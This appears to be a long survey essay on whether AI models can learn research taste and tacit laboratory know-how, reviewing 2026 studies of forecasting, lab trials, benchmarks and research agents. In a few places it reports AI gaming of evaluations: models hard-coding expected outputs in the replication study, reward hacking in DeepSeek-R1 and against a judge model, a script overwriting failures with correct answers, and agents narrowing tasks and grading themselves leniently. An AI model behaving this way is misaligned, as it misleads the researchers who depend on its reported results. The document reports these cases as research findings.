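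Wang and colleagues tested whether records from one laboratory would help in another, using five environments that all involve training small language models from scratch. They gave Opus 5 a total of 244 records from four of the environments and asked about 71 changes in the fifth, after removing those changes and close variants from the records. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, less than half the improvement from local records, although the two tests used different sets of changes. The improvement was clearly above zero in three of the five environments. The shortfall in choosing experiments fell by 52% on average. It fell by 78% in the case highlighted in the abstract, and grew slightly in one environment.

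The simple look-up method shows how past results can mislead in a new setting. Muon is a method for adjusting a network's internal settings during training. Versions of it had helped in most environments, so the look-up method predicted that one proposed for an environment called Nanochat would improve performance by 0.018. It made performance worse by 0.036, because Nanochat's starting recipe already used Muon. Opus 5, which had read the setup but had no records, predicted that performance would worsen by 0.035. Its general knowledge was more useful here than a colleague who said only that "Muon worked for us" would have been.

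### Does the file pay for itself?

Wang and colleagues tested whether better rankings lead to better results by replaying a research project in the first environment. In each of eight rounds, the model chose three of the available experiments. Its best gain was 15.8% higher when it started with 244 records from the same environment than when it started with none, and 11.6% higher when the 244 records came from other environments.

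Those percentages don't account for the cost of producing the starting records. An experiment in this environment took about 18 hours of chip time on average, so running the 24 experiments the model chose would cost about $1,300, and producing the 244 local records would cost about $13,000. Spending ten times the project's budget to improve its result by 16% would make little sense. The records are worthwhile if someone already has them, or if many later projects can use them. This favours organisations with old logs, such as the AI companies.

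The gains are also small compared with the noise. In the first environment, the records reduced the average shortfall by 0.0021 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Retraining the same model with a different random seed typically changes its score by about 0.005. The benefit should be detectable over many decisions, but a researcher might not notice it in any single one.

This study's estimate of how much private records help should be read with caution. Its records are tidy and complete, and the people who ran the study made them for this purpose, whereas old notebooks have gaps and vague entries. Unlike the chemistry experiments with degraded data, the study did not remove the failures and keep the successes, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from knowing what didn't work. Some of the benefit surely comes from learning how a particular setup behaves,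 which a newly hired expert would also have to learn. The study measures what a model gains from records, but no human experts took part, and a person with years in the same environment might do better than the model with records, or worse than the model without them.

### Old records and new proposals

A researcher also has to come up with experiments, and it is less clear how much records help with that. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a related project from some of the same people, put 300 records into the prompts of two models and then ran the experiments the models proposed.

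The records helped the smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, a great deal. On standard language models, its average proposal went from making results worse by 7.9 thousandths of a bit per byte to improving them by 4.0. The average gain for the stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.2, but the share of its proposals that did harm fell from 53% to 30%. On diffusion models, GPT-6 Sol's average gain more than doubled, and none of its proposals did harm. When every record came from other model families, the records helped neither model much. Perhaps a strong model already has most of the information it could get from 300 records about standard language models, but still benefits from information about what to avoid.

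Lin and colleagues then used a model with 100 records as a judge to train the smaller model to make better proposals. At first, the judge ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. During training, the proposals moved away from anything in the records, and the judge's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. The judge had overrated one kind of change, so training produced more and more of it. Adding the results of a few dozen new experiments at intervals kept the judge's accuracy above 60%. A private record thus becomes less useful as research moves on, unless its owner keeps running experiments and adding the results.

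### Reading a training run from its first fifth

Zhao, Li and colleagues came to a similar view of records in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026), using a different kind of forecast. They gave models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs from public logs, along with the run's settings and code, and asked for the rest of the curve. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last value seen and 1 for a perfect forecast.

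On smooth curves, which track how well a model is learning to predict text, the best language model scored 0.66, and the best curve-fitting program, which had no information about the experiment, scored 0.62. On the noisier curves from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. So general knowledge about training helped most where the curve provided little information.

When Zhao and colleagues added the three most similar past runs from a database of 1,726 to the prompt, the error on smooth curves fell by 39%. With a database of 17, the nearest match was rarely close, so the improvement was only 10% and could have been chance. Letting the models work as agents, with the files, code execution and up to twenty steps, added little and cost two to five times as much. Wang and colleagues likewise found that past results helped more than extra thinking.

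The two studies differ in who could have such records. Every run in this database was public, so anyone could get the same benefit without private experience by collecting the logs and giving the model the right ones. Given the same three past runs, a specialised curve-fitting program did as well as the language model, so the advantage came mostly from the data.

When allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, every general-purpose monitor missed more than half of the runs that later failed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benchmark shows how much of practitioners' tacit knowledge the models have acquired. Testing that would require a comparison with human practitioners, but the study compares the models only with other software. If a single curve contains no sign of a coming failure, an experienced engineer might miss it too.

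### Where nobody has run the test

All of these AI experiments are short. Bansal and colleagues stopped each run after 15 minutes, and a TasteVal attempt lasts at most five days, whereas Bissell's papers took four to six years each. Every test also used a problem that someone else had chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn count problem choice as part of research taste but say they don't measure it. They also found no truly new component in any submission, from a model or a person, so the tasks seem to reward good tuning and combining of known methods.

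Results in AI research also depend unusually little on who does the work. Bansal and colleagues had two different models carry out the same 66 ideas. The results were at least nearly the same in 58 cases, and identical in 25 of those. Code specifies an experiment almost completely, unlike a paragraph about pork fat or breast cells. Good forecasts in AI research are therefore weak evidence that models can predict results in fields where the description leaves out what matters. The survey experiments are also almost completely specified by their text, and the bacterial case tested only the idea.

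Human experts, too, may be poor at judging projects that take years, since each of them sees so few to the end. The specialists who did no better than chance give some reason to doubt that experts would do well here. Models and experts could be compared on such projects without waiting a decade, because funders keep old proposals, including rejected ones, along with the reviewers' opinions of them. Someone could train a model only on text from before a given year, have it rank that year's proposals, and compare its ranking and the reviewers' with what the projects eventually produced. Rejected projects that nobody carried out would have no outcome, so the comparison would cover only ideas that someone had thought worth trying.

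## Trials of AI help with laboratory work and with unfinished research

The forecasting tests required no laboratory work, which also takes knowledge of practical details, the ability to diagnose what went wrong, and manual skill. A language model can offer details and diagnoses, but a person or a machine has to do the handling. When an experiment fails despite AI help, it therefore matters which of these abilities was missing, because a better model could correct bad advice, but a person who lacks manual skill may need training that no text can replace.

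### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

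Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it. The list of available materials included some that the tasks did not require. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and email and messaging were blocked, so they had no human expert to ask.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The main outcome was success at the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded at all three, as did five of the 76 without it.

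So few people succeeded in either group that the comparison is weak evidence about whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results for individual tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 53 people (69%) succeeded in growing cells, compared with 42 (55%) in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance on a one-sided test for improvement, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. When they pooled the tasks after seeing the data, they estimated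 that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little and are unlikely to have tripled the chance of success.

For the question of tacit knowledge, I would weigh the internet group's success with cells at least as heavily.

Researchers usually learn from someone working beside them how to keep cells free of contamination and how to judge by eye whether they are healthy. Hong and colleagues had therefore expected the task to be hard, but more than half of the novices without AI learned it in eight weeks with nobody to show them.

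Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. A learner has to see or feel what Collins calls ostensive knowledge, and here seeing it on film often seems to have been enough. This know-how was public, though not as text. It was for growing a very widely used type of cell, which many people have had reason to film, whereas nobody had made a video about greasing a thread for a sapphire crystal.

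Between the second and eighth weeks, novices in the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

### Wrong plans and unpractised hands

The DNA task was the only one of the five in which the AI group succeeded less often than the internet group. Participants first had to work out from the sequences which pieces of DNA to join and how to join them, which takes no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the trial recorded 56 as requesting the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seem to have happened during the lab work.

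Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The new count looks at what each person did in their last attempt:

| AI group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
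| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Used the right pieces and the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, and the models had often given them wrong advice. Among the 29 with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

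That is probably too optimistic, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. And 17 of the 29 still failed despite having a workable plan, so a lack of practical skill or advice remained an obstacle. But the trial is much weaker evidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier than its main result suggests, because anyone with the sequences and enough expertise could have found the right plan on paper.

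The advice is also out of date. The trial began with models such as Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial with current models could well show a larger benefit.

### Reading results that no journal would print

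A researcher diagnosing a failed experiment has to interpret results that are often messier than those in journals, where authors tend to print their clearest images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of how well AI agents do this in November 2026. OpenAI points out that tests built from published figures may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that are part of everyday laboratory work.

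BioBasicsBench tests AI models on 100 tasks drawn from real experiments. The models must interpret images and instrument readings, spot errors and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion. OpenAI built the test with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese report on AI in laboratories. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

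Two of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes look more like carelessness than inexperience. When counting bacterial colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted some empty spots, and its total was about 12% too high. In another task, it correctly told two patterns apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. A student in the first week of a laboratory course could avoid the counting error without having seen hundreds of failed experiments.

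### Knowing the biology and choosing the wrong experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how well AI models choose the next step in research, using 20 decisions in drug discovery and genomics drawn from private laboratory records. The model receives the records that existed at the time, but not what the laboratory concluded or did. It then commits to a next step, which is scored against 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's real decision.

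GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The five models tested met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No model met any of the thirteen criteria about which experiment should come first.

One task involved four compounds that kill cells. One compound set off a much stronger early response than the others, and the records did not show whether this response helped kill the cells or merely accompanied their death. Four of the five models designed the experiment that would settle this but ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra one more sentence: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Its score rose from 4 to 15 of 20 criteria.

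They tried similar hints on four other decisions that every model had got wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got all four right. They conclude that the models already have the knowledge but fail to use it. This fits the results, but the hints came from people who knew the answers, and each hint pointed to what mattered. Experienced colleagues give the same kind of help when they tell a newcomer which remark in a methods book to take seriously. Collins counted differences in what two people pay attention to as a form of tacit knowledge, so a model could have all the biological knowledge and still lack the colleague's tacit knowledge.

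There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. Gamow Labs, where the three work, sells this kind of data, and it made tasks harder when a model passed them too easily. The criteria also treat the laboratory's decision as correct, although another good laboratory might have chosen differently. Each hint had only one run. Even so, it is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write down research taste that a single sentence corrected a decision, at least if the same sentence works on decisions its writer has not seen.

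### Equipment with a fault that nobody mentioned

Some know-how applies to only one machine. For example, a pump may deliver slightly less than its setting, and the people who use it learn to compensate. The general literature on a technique can't contain this, so a model has to learn it from the machine's users or by experiment.

A project called AI Scientists' Last Exam tested whether models could find by experiment what the written record leaves out. According to DeepTech, the organisers connected seven models to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore. A model proposed a recipe, the equipment mixed it, sensors measured the result, and the model chose the next recipe. The project ran 4,079 real experiments.

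Most tasks that asked for the best recipe allowed only 12 rounds, and the models rarely met the strict standard. They matched a target colour in 3 of 54 runs in Sydney with four ingredients, and in none of 54 with eight. Simulations were far easier, with GPT-5.5 scoring 90.74 for optimisation in simulation and 16.46 on the real equipment.

In some runs, the organisers also made the equipment dispense the wrong amounts without telling the model. The models got back to the target range in 12 of the 20 affected runs. In one, Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed a similar mismatch but attributed it to noise, and never recovered.

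Claude's check was what a good technician would have done, so Claude had the relevant know-how but failed to follow through. The 12 recoveries show that models can sometimes learn a machine's quirks from a few measurements, without access to anyone's experience of it. They don't show which model is best at this, because Gemini, the top scorer on the ordinary recipe tasks, faced the fault only three times and failed each time.

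Models do better when they can make many attempts. In another project that DeepTech describes, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins outside living cells and cut production costs by about 40% compared with the previous best.

Few laboratories can work like this. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes the Stanford data scientist James Zou as saying that automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. Hall also describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT on a survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the previous two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog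 of untested hypotheses had grown.

The survey recruited through online panels and may have attracted heavy users of AI. Its results also don't explain why laboratory work is slow. Missing know-how could be part of the reason, but some delays, such as waiting for cells to grow, would remain even if all of that know-how were published.

### Practice at filling the gaps in a paper

In computational research, an AI agent can do all of the work itself, so manual skill is not a factor, but papers still leave out details. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to cope with these omissions. Their company, Inherent, made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and its scientific uses, removing one results figure for each task. An agent gets the rest of the paper, an hour, and a seventh of a powerful chip, and has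 to run an experiment that reproduces the missing figure. The original experiment would often take too long, so the agent must also decide how to scale it down while preserving what it was meant to show.

The agent, Faraday, is a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters that gives instructions to a much larger coding model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. During training, an AI judge scored each of Faraday's attempts after comparing the result with the original figure and examining the code and experimental design. Faraday then became more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores.

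Faraday scored higher than both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of the tasks from scientific papers, a type of task it had not trained on. Its average score on these tasks was 8% above GPT-5.5's and 6% above Claude's. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday was more likely to build the mechanism a paper describes, whereas the other models sometimes wrote the expected output directly into the code.

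The gain is modest, and Faraday was trained to satisfy the same kind of judge that graded the test. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but their comparison used attempts on which the judge had already rated it better. The papers were famous, so the models may have learned about them elsewhere.

Still, Faraday improved without seeing any laboratory's private records. It attempted to reproduce published work and learned from the results, which are a kind of outcome data. This method depends on attempts being quick and easy to repeat. When a machine-learning paper leaves out a number, an agent can try three plausible values within an hour. When the cancer papers left out the number of cells per mouse, the replicators would have needed a new group of mice to test each guess.

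### Six days on an unanswered question

Replication starts from a known result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents the questions of two papers that had not yet been published, and had people who had written those papers grade the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character.

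Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for computing, and access to the open web. The graders scored the papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the data paper got a 1, both clear rejections.

The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These biases probably didn't decide the outcome, because both papers also broke the conference's page limit, which is grounds for rejection without review.

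The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost everything that broke, including four rented machines that kept crashing, so the problem was not a lack of practical computing know-how. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

The agents also had sensible ideas. Both graders said that the early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. So in these two cases, a model that had learned from published work started from roughly the same place as specialists. The specialists then spent months finding out what worked, while the agents gave up on their ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a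 paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist.

This is nearly the reverse of the weakness Bisht and colleagues describe, in which models keep a hypothesis they should drop. It also complicates the idea that an AI system can make up for missing records by producing its own failures. These agents had the means to do so, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

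### Missing experience or poor use of advice

Inexperience could explain some of this. Someone who has seen many projects fail knows that a negative first result often means the test was bad. People seldom learn this from the written record, as the sapphire case showed.

Missing information does not seem to be the whole explanation, because supplying it did not solve the problems. The agents had instructions to explore for longer but did not follow them. AI reviewers also raised many of the same objections to the agents' drafts as the human graders, including that the data were hand-picked. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

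Emphasis may explain the contrast with the one-sentence hints in LabBench. Each hint named a single thing to attend to, whereas the AI reviews listed the fatal flaws among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. A large part of research taste is knowing which criticism should make you start again, and an agent without that judgment could read a correct diagnosis and still not act on it.

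A second run on the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, while the first run left most of its budget unspent. Both models are now out of date. In TasteVal, the newer Opus 5.5 used computing time better than experts did, but it received a score after every proposal, which it would not get when working on an open question.

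The pattern extends beyond AI research. *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, in directions the original scientists had proposed. The agents checked their own work too leniently, seldom abandoned a failing approach, and narrowed the task the scientists had set. Agents that worked longer did not reliably produce better papers.

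## Attempts to record what used to go unwritten

The agents that gave up on their ideas too soon at least left complete logs of what they had tried. Human researchers seldom do, because keeping one takes time and they can't write down habits they haven't noticed. Some people are trying to record more of this work by filming scientists, publishing the logs of projects that went badly, or handing experiments to machines that save every result.

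### Cameras over the laboratory bench

For at least twenty years, scientists have been looking for better ways than papers to pass on practical know-how. In 2006 the biologist Moshe Pritsker founded JoVE, a journal that publishes videos of complex experiments. In 2014 the biologist Lenny Teytelman created Protocols.io, a website where researchers share and discuss protocols. Laboratories use it to train newcomers after the people who were best at a procedure have left, according to The New York Times (2026).

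A video can convey know-how that a learner has to see, and a full protocol can restore details that a journal had no room for. But both contain what their makers thought was worth including. A video might happen to show where a vial stood on a magnetic stirrer, but nobody would point it out.

Transfyr, a start-up that emerged from secrecy in August 2026 with $25 million from investors, tries to record everything and work out later what mattered. In a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, most of its scientists wear small cameras on headbands, and three more cameras film each workstation from above. Instead of keeping notebooks, the scientists quietly describe their work into microphones. AI software turns the footage into a written description of each action, including how many times someone pipetted a liquid up and down. The system also tracks the lot numbers of glove boxes, in case fumes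 from the gloves affect an experiment.

Transfyr's best example so far comes from filming technicians as they extracted RNA from cells. One of them, Charlie Low, had a reputation for getting experiments to work. The recording showed that she let a 90-second reaction run for 120 seconds, because she started her timer after the reaction had begun. The extra time improved the extraction.

Collins calls this unrecognized knowledge. An interview would not have uncovered it, because Low would have said that she waited 90 seconds. A camera would also have recorded any failed attempts. Jonathan Livny, who runs Low's laboratory and has collaborated with Transfyr, says that very good experimenters often forget the twenty times they did something another way and it failed.

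A recording can suggest which habits matter but can't prove that they do. Suppose the system films five technicians who usually succeed and five who usually don't, and notes 1,000 small habits that each person has or lacks at random. About two of those habits would separate the two groups perfectly by chance alone. Someone has to test each promising habit by changing it and comparing the results, which is easy to do with a reaction time and much harder with a way of handling mice. The New York Times doesn't report how much the extra 30 seconds helped, or how many extractions Transfyr compared.

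Brian Nosek, who studies replication at the University of Virginia, has suggested testing the whole approach by tracking half of the experiments in 50 laboratories and comparing their progress with that of the untracked half. This might understate the benefit, because someone who learns a trick from a filmed experiment can also use it in an unfilmed one. Filming every experiment in 25 of the laboratories and none in the other 25 would avoid that problem. Neither version would show whether a model trained on the recordings could give useful advice to a laboratory whose work was not in the recordings.

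Collins is optimistic about Transfyr in molecular biology, which he considers mature, but he doubts that it would reveal much in fields where scientists agree on far less. The experimenter's regress is a good reason for this doubt, because software can link habits to success only if people agree on which runs succeeded. Technicians can measure how much RNA they got, but physicists could have filmed every movement around Weber's detectors and still disagreed about whether he had found gravitational waves.

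Filming may capture know-how that nobody noticed and some that nobody could describe, but it doesn't solve the problem of secrecy. Transfyr's customers include a diagnostics company, and footage that stays inside a company doesn't add to the public record. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider software that would passively collect traces of human research. They think this raises serious privacy problems and is much less clearly feasible than collecting traces from AI agents, whose work is already on a computer.

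### What machine-learning teams have published about their failures

Machine-learning researchers don't need cameras either, since most of their work passes through software that can log it. Most of what their papers leave out is material that someone kept private, so publication alone could close much of the gap.

The best-known example is the logbook that Meta published in 2022 with OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The logbook is 114 pages long, according to the forum post *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*. The accompanying paper, *OPT* (2022), reports that over two months of training on 992 chips, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team took more than 100 machines out of use. *OPT-175B*, an online reference page, estimates that the training job was running only 52–59% of the time.

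The model's loss, a measure of its errors that should fall during training, also repeatedly shot up. The team tried one remedy after another without starting training over. Early in training, lowering a limit on the size of the updates from 1.0 to 0.3 helped. The team also tried a simpler method of updating the model, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. A paper that gave only the final recipe would have left out the failed method.

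Other teams have had an easier time. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two chip failures a week while training a model of almost the same size, and a single jump in the loss, from which the model quickly recovered. The two projects differed in too many ways for a reader to tell why BLOOM's training went more smoothly. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware problems almost every week on 480 chips, which the team handled by keeping four spare machines ready and restarting from a recent saved copy.

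*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that teams have rarely released full logbooks, and gives Meta's as its example. *Publicly available training LLM/VLM logbooks* (2024), a list in an online engineering handbook, calls such logs one of the best sources on unstable training runs. It groups the ones it has found under only three years, 2021 to 2023.

Researchers can more easily include a short account of failures in an ordinary paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason, has a section on unsuccessful attempts. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of an argument instead of only the final answer. The team found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct. The model being trained also learned to earn high scores without reasoning better.

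The other attempt was Monte Carlo tree search, the method the program AlphaGo used to explore possible moves in Go. Text allows far more continuations than a board game does, and the search relies on a second model to estimate which ones are promising. DeepSeek found that second model hard to train. It concluded that tree search can still improve a finished model's answers, but that using it to make a model improve itself repeatedly remains a significant challenge.

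These few paragraphs could save another team months, or discourage it from trying an idea that would work with a better scoring model. To judge which is more likely, a reader would want to know how hard DeepSeek tried. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, points out that the report places both attempts early in the project but doesn't specify whether they came before or after R1-Zero, the team's first successful version. An idea that failed before the team had a working training method is more worth retrying than one that failed afterwards.

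*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models, goes further and teaches from mistakes as well. Hugging Face complains that published reports "only show what worked". Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) summarises the most expensive mistake. To speed up training, engineers had split each layer of a 3-billion-parameter model across several chips. Each chip should have started with its own seed, the number that determines a sequence of random numbers, but a bug gave them all the same one. The team noticed only after the model had trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and was doing worse than expected. They had to restart training from the beginning.

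All of these accounts come from teams that finished a model and understood at least some of what had gone wrong. Projects that collapse usually don't produce a paper where unsuccessful attempts could be reported. An AI trained on these accounts would therefore learn more about how successful projects struggle, but not about which projects fail altogether.

### The logs that AI companies keep to themselves

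The leading AI companies presumably have much larger records of the same kind, covering abandoned projects as well as finished ones, but little public evidence supports this.

Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an essay from an investment firm, describes one use of such records. Anthropic took 129 decisions from real sessions with Claude Code, its coding tool, between January and March 2026. It showed models the work up to the point where a person had taken a detour and asked them what should happen next. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the older Claude Opus 4.5.

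Anthropic had picked moments when the human decision left room for improvement. On 127 other decisions, where the person had already chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Since Anthropic chose how many decisions of each kind to include, these figures don't show how often a model would beat a researcher in ordinary work.

The test shows that at least one company has logs in which it can connect a decision with what followed, and that it has used them to evaluate models. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that the company also trains models on these logs, that they contain thousands of failed training runs, or that a model trained on them would have better research taste. The best support for the last guess is the improvement Wang and colleagues measured when they gave a model past records, though they did not retrain it.

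Only the owner of such logs, or someone it authorizes, can train a model on them. The company's researchers, who have watched hundreds of runs fail, may no longer have data that couldn't be used to train their employer's model. People outside the company can benefit from the logs through its public models only if those models were trained on them, and the company has good reason not to let a product reveal what the logs contain.

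Air Street Press argues that biology has no equivalent, because biologists reason in corridors, in chat messages and at whiteboards, and the results arrive weeks later somewhere else. Alasdair Russell, who leads a genome-editing group at Cambridge, is trying to build one. His group records its discussions as a graph of ideas, which shows when a meeting splits an idea into two plausible experiments and when someone quietly stops working on an idea. Even a good notebook would normally miss an abandoned idea, because people don't write an entry when they lose interest.

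### Machines that save every result

An automated laboratory doesn't have to reconstruct what people did, because it carries out the experiments itself. The idea is older than language models. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes two robots he helped build. Adam, reported in the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them, ran the experiments and revised their probabilities. Eve, reported in 2015, screened potential drugs and used each set of results to choose which to test next.

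Later systems work faster. Air Street Press describes a mobile robot in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten features of a mixture that uses light to drive a reaction. It found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. People had chosen the goal and the ingredients, so the robot did not have to decide which question was worth asking. But it recorded every poor mixture it tried, and those results affected its next experiments.

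Language models can now also write laboratory notebook entries. In *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026), Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo Bioworks, describes how strange it was to see one for the first time.

These laboratories replace human hands with machine settings, which are easy to save. They also remove the temptation to leave out a bad day's results. But they don't record factors they have no sensor for. In one case, the light from an automated scanner hid a chemical's effect on worms' lifespans. People also still look after these laboratories, as Sisson (2026) describes in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. A student who learns which noise means the robot arm is about to jam has gained new tacit knowledge about the robot. King thinks machines can automate each separate part of science, but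 he still rates humans above them in tacit experimental understanding.

Computational research needs no robots, so agents can run every experiment themselves. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The people supplied computers, budgets and topics, and were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models. They exchanged about 9,500 messages and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. All of this is public, including the messages.

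Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary psychology articles that Scheel and colleagues counted. Once the organisers' system gave negative and positive results the same credit, agents cited both equally often. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

So agents will report failures if nothing discourages them. The low success rate is weaker evidence of good science, because poor hypotheses or weak tests would also produce it. Two AI judges gave the agents' papers higher scores for rigour than human papers, but Maier explains that the overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replications, and that papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from human ones. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists'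 outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' research.

The agents were much worse at interpreting their failures. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a result that wasn't statistically significant as proof that no effect existed. At one point, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. One script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer, so a model trained on its output would have learned that the method worked.

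### Why a log entry does not explain a failure

An experiment can fail because the idea was wrong, because a person or machine carried it out badly, or because the test was too weak to detect a real effect. The log entry may look the same in each case. As an example, Ding describes a new version of an antibody that shows no sign of binding to its target. The antibody may bind weakly, which is what the experimenter wanted to know, but it's also possible that the cells made very little of it or that it folded into the wrong shape. A model that learned "this antibody doesn't bind" from the entry could have learned something false.

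Hugging Face's random-seed bug shows how long an accurate log can mislead. Until the team found the bug, its records showed disappointing results from a training recipe that was not at fault. If the team had abandoned the project after half a trillion tokens, the log would have gone into an archive as evidence against the recipe, even though every number in it was correct.

A weak test causes a different error. Suppose agents test 200 ideas, half of which work, and useless ideas pass the test 5% of the time.

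| Chance that the test detects an idea that works | Null results from ideas that work | Null results from ideas that don't | Share of null results that would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| 50% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 20% | 80 | 95 | 46% |

With the weakest test, someone who labelled every null result "does not work" would be wrong nearly half the time. A log can prevent this error only if it records the size of the experiment and how much results vary between identical runs. Human authors often omit these details too. Air Street Press cites a survey of 234 negative studies in leading medical journals, only 30% of which discussed statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

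More complete records don't by themselves lead to better conclusions. *HydroMind* (2026) tested this with a language model agent that did research on models of water flow. When the agent had only general tools, 30% of its claims failed when the researchers rechecked them. All of these failed claims presented random variation as a definite difference. Adding tools that recorded the code and settings behind every claim lowered the share to 20%. It fell to 5% when the agent also followed a research procedure in which it wrote down what would count as a difference before seeing the final results.

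With only 84 claims in all, an average of 28 per version, the exact percentages are uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because a record lets someone find an error later, whereas a criterion written in advance can prevent it, much as registered reports do for human researchers.

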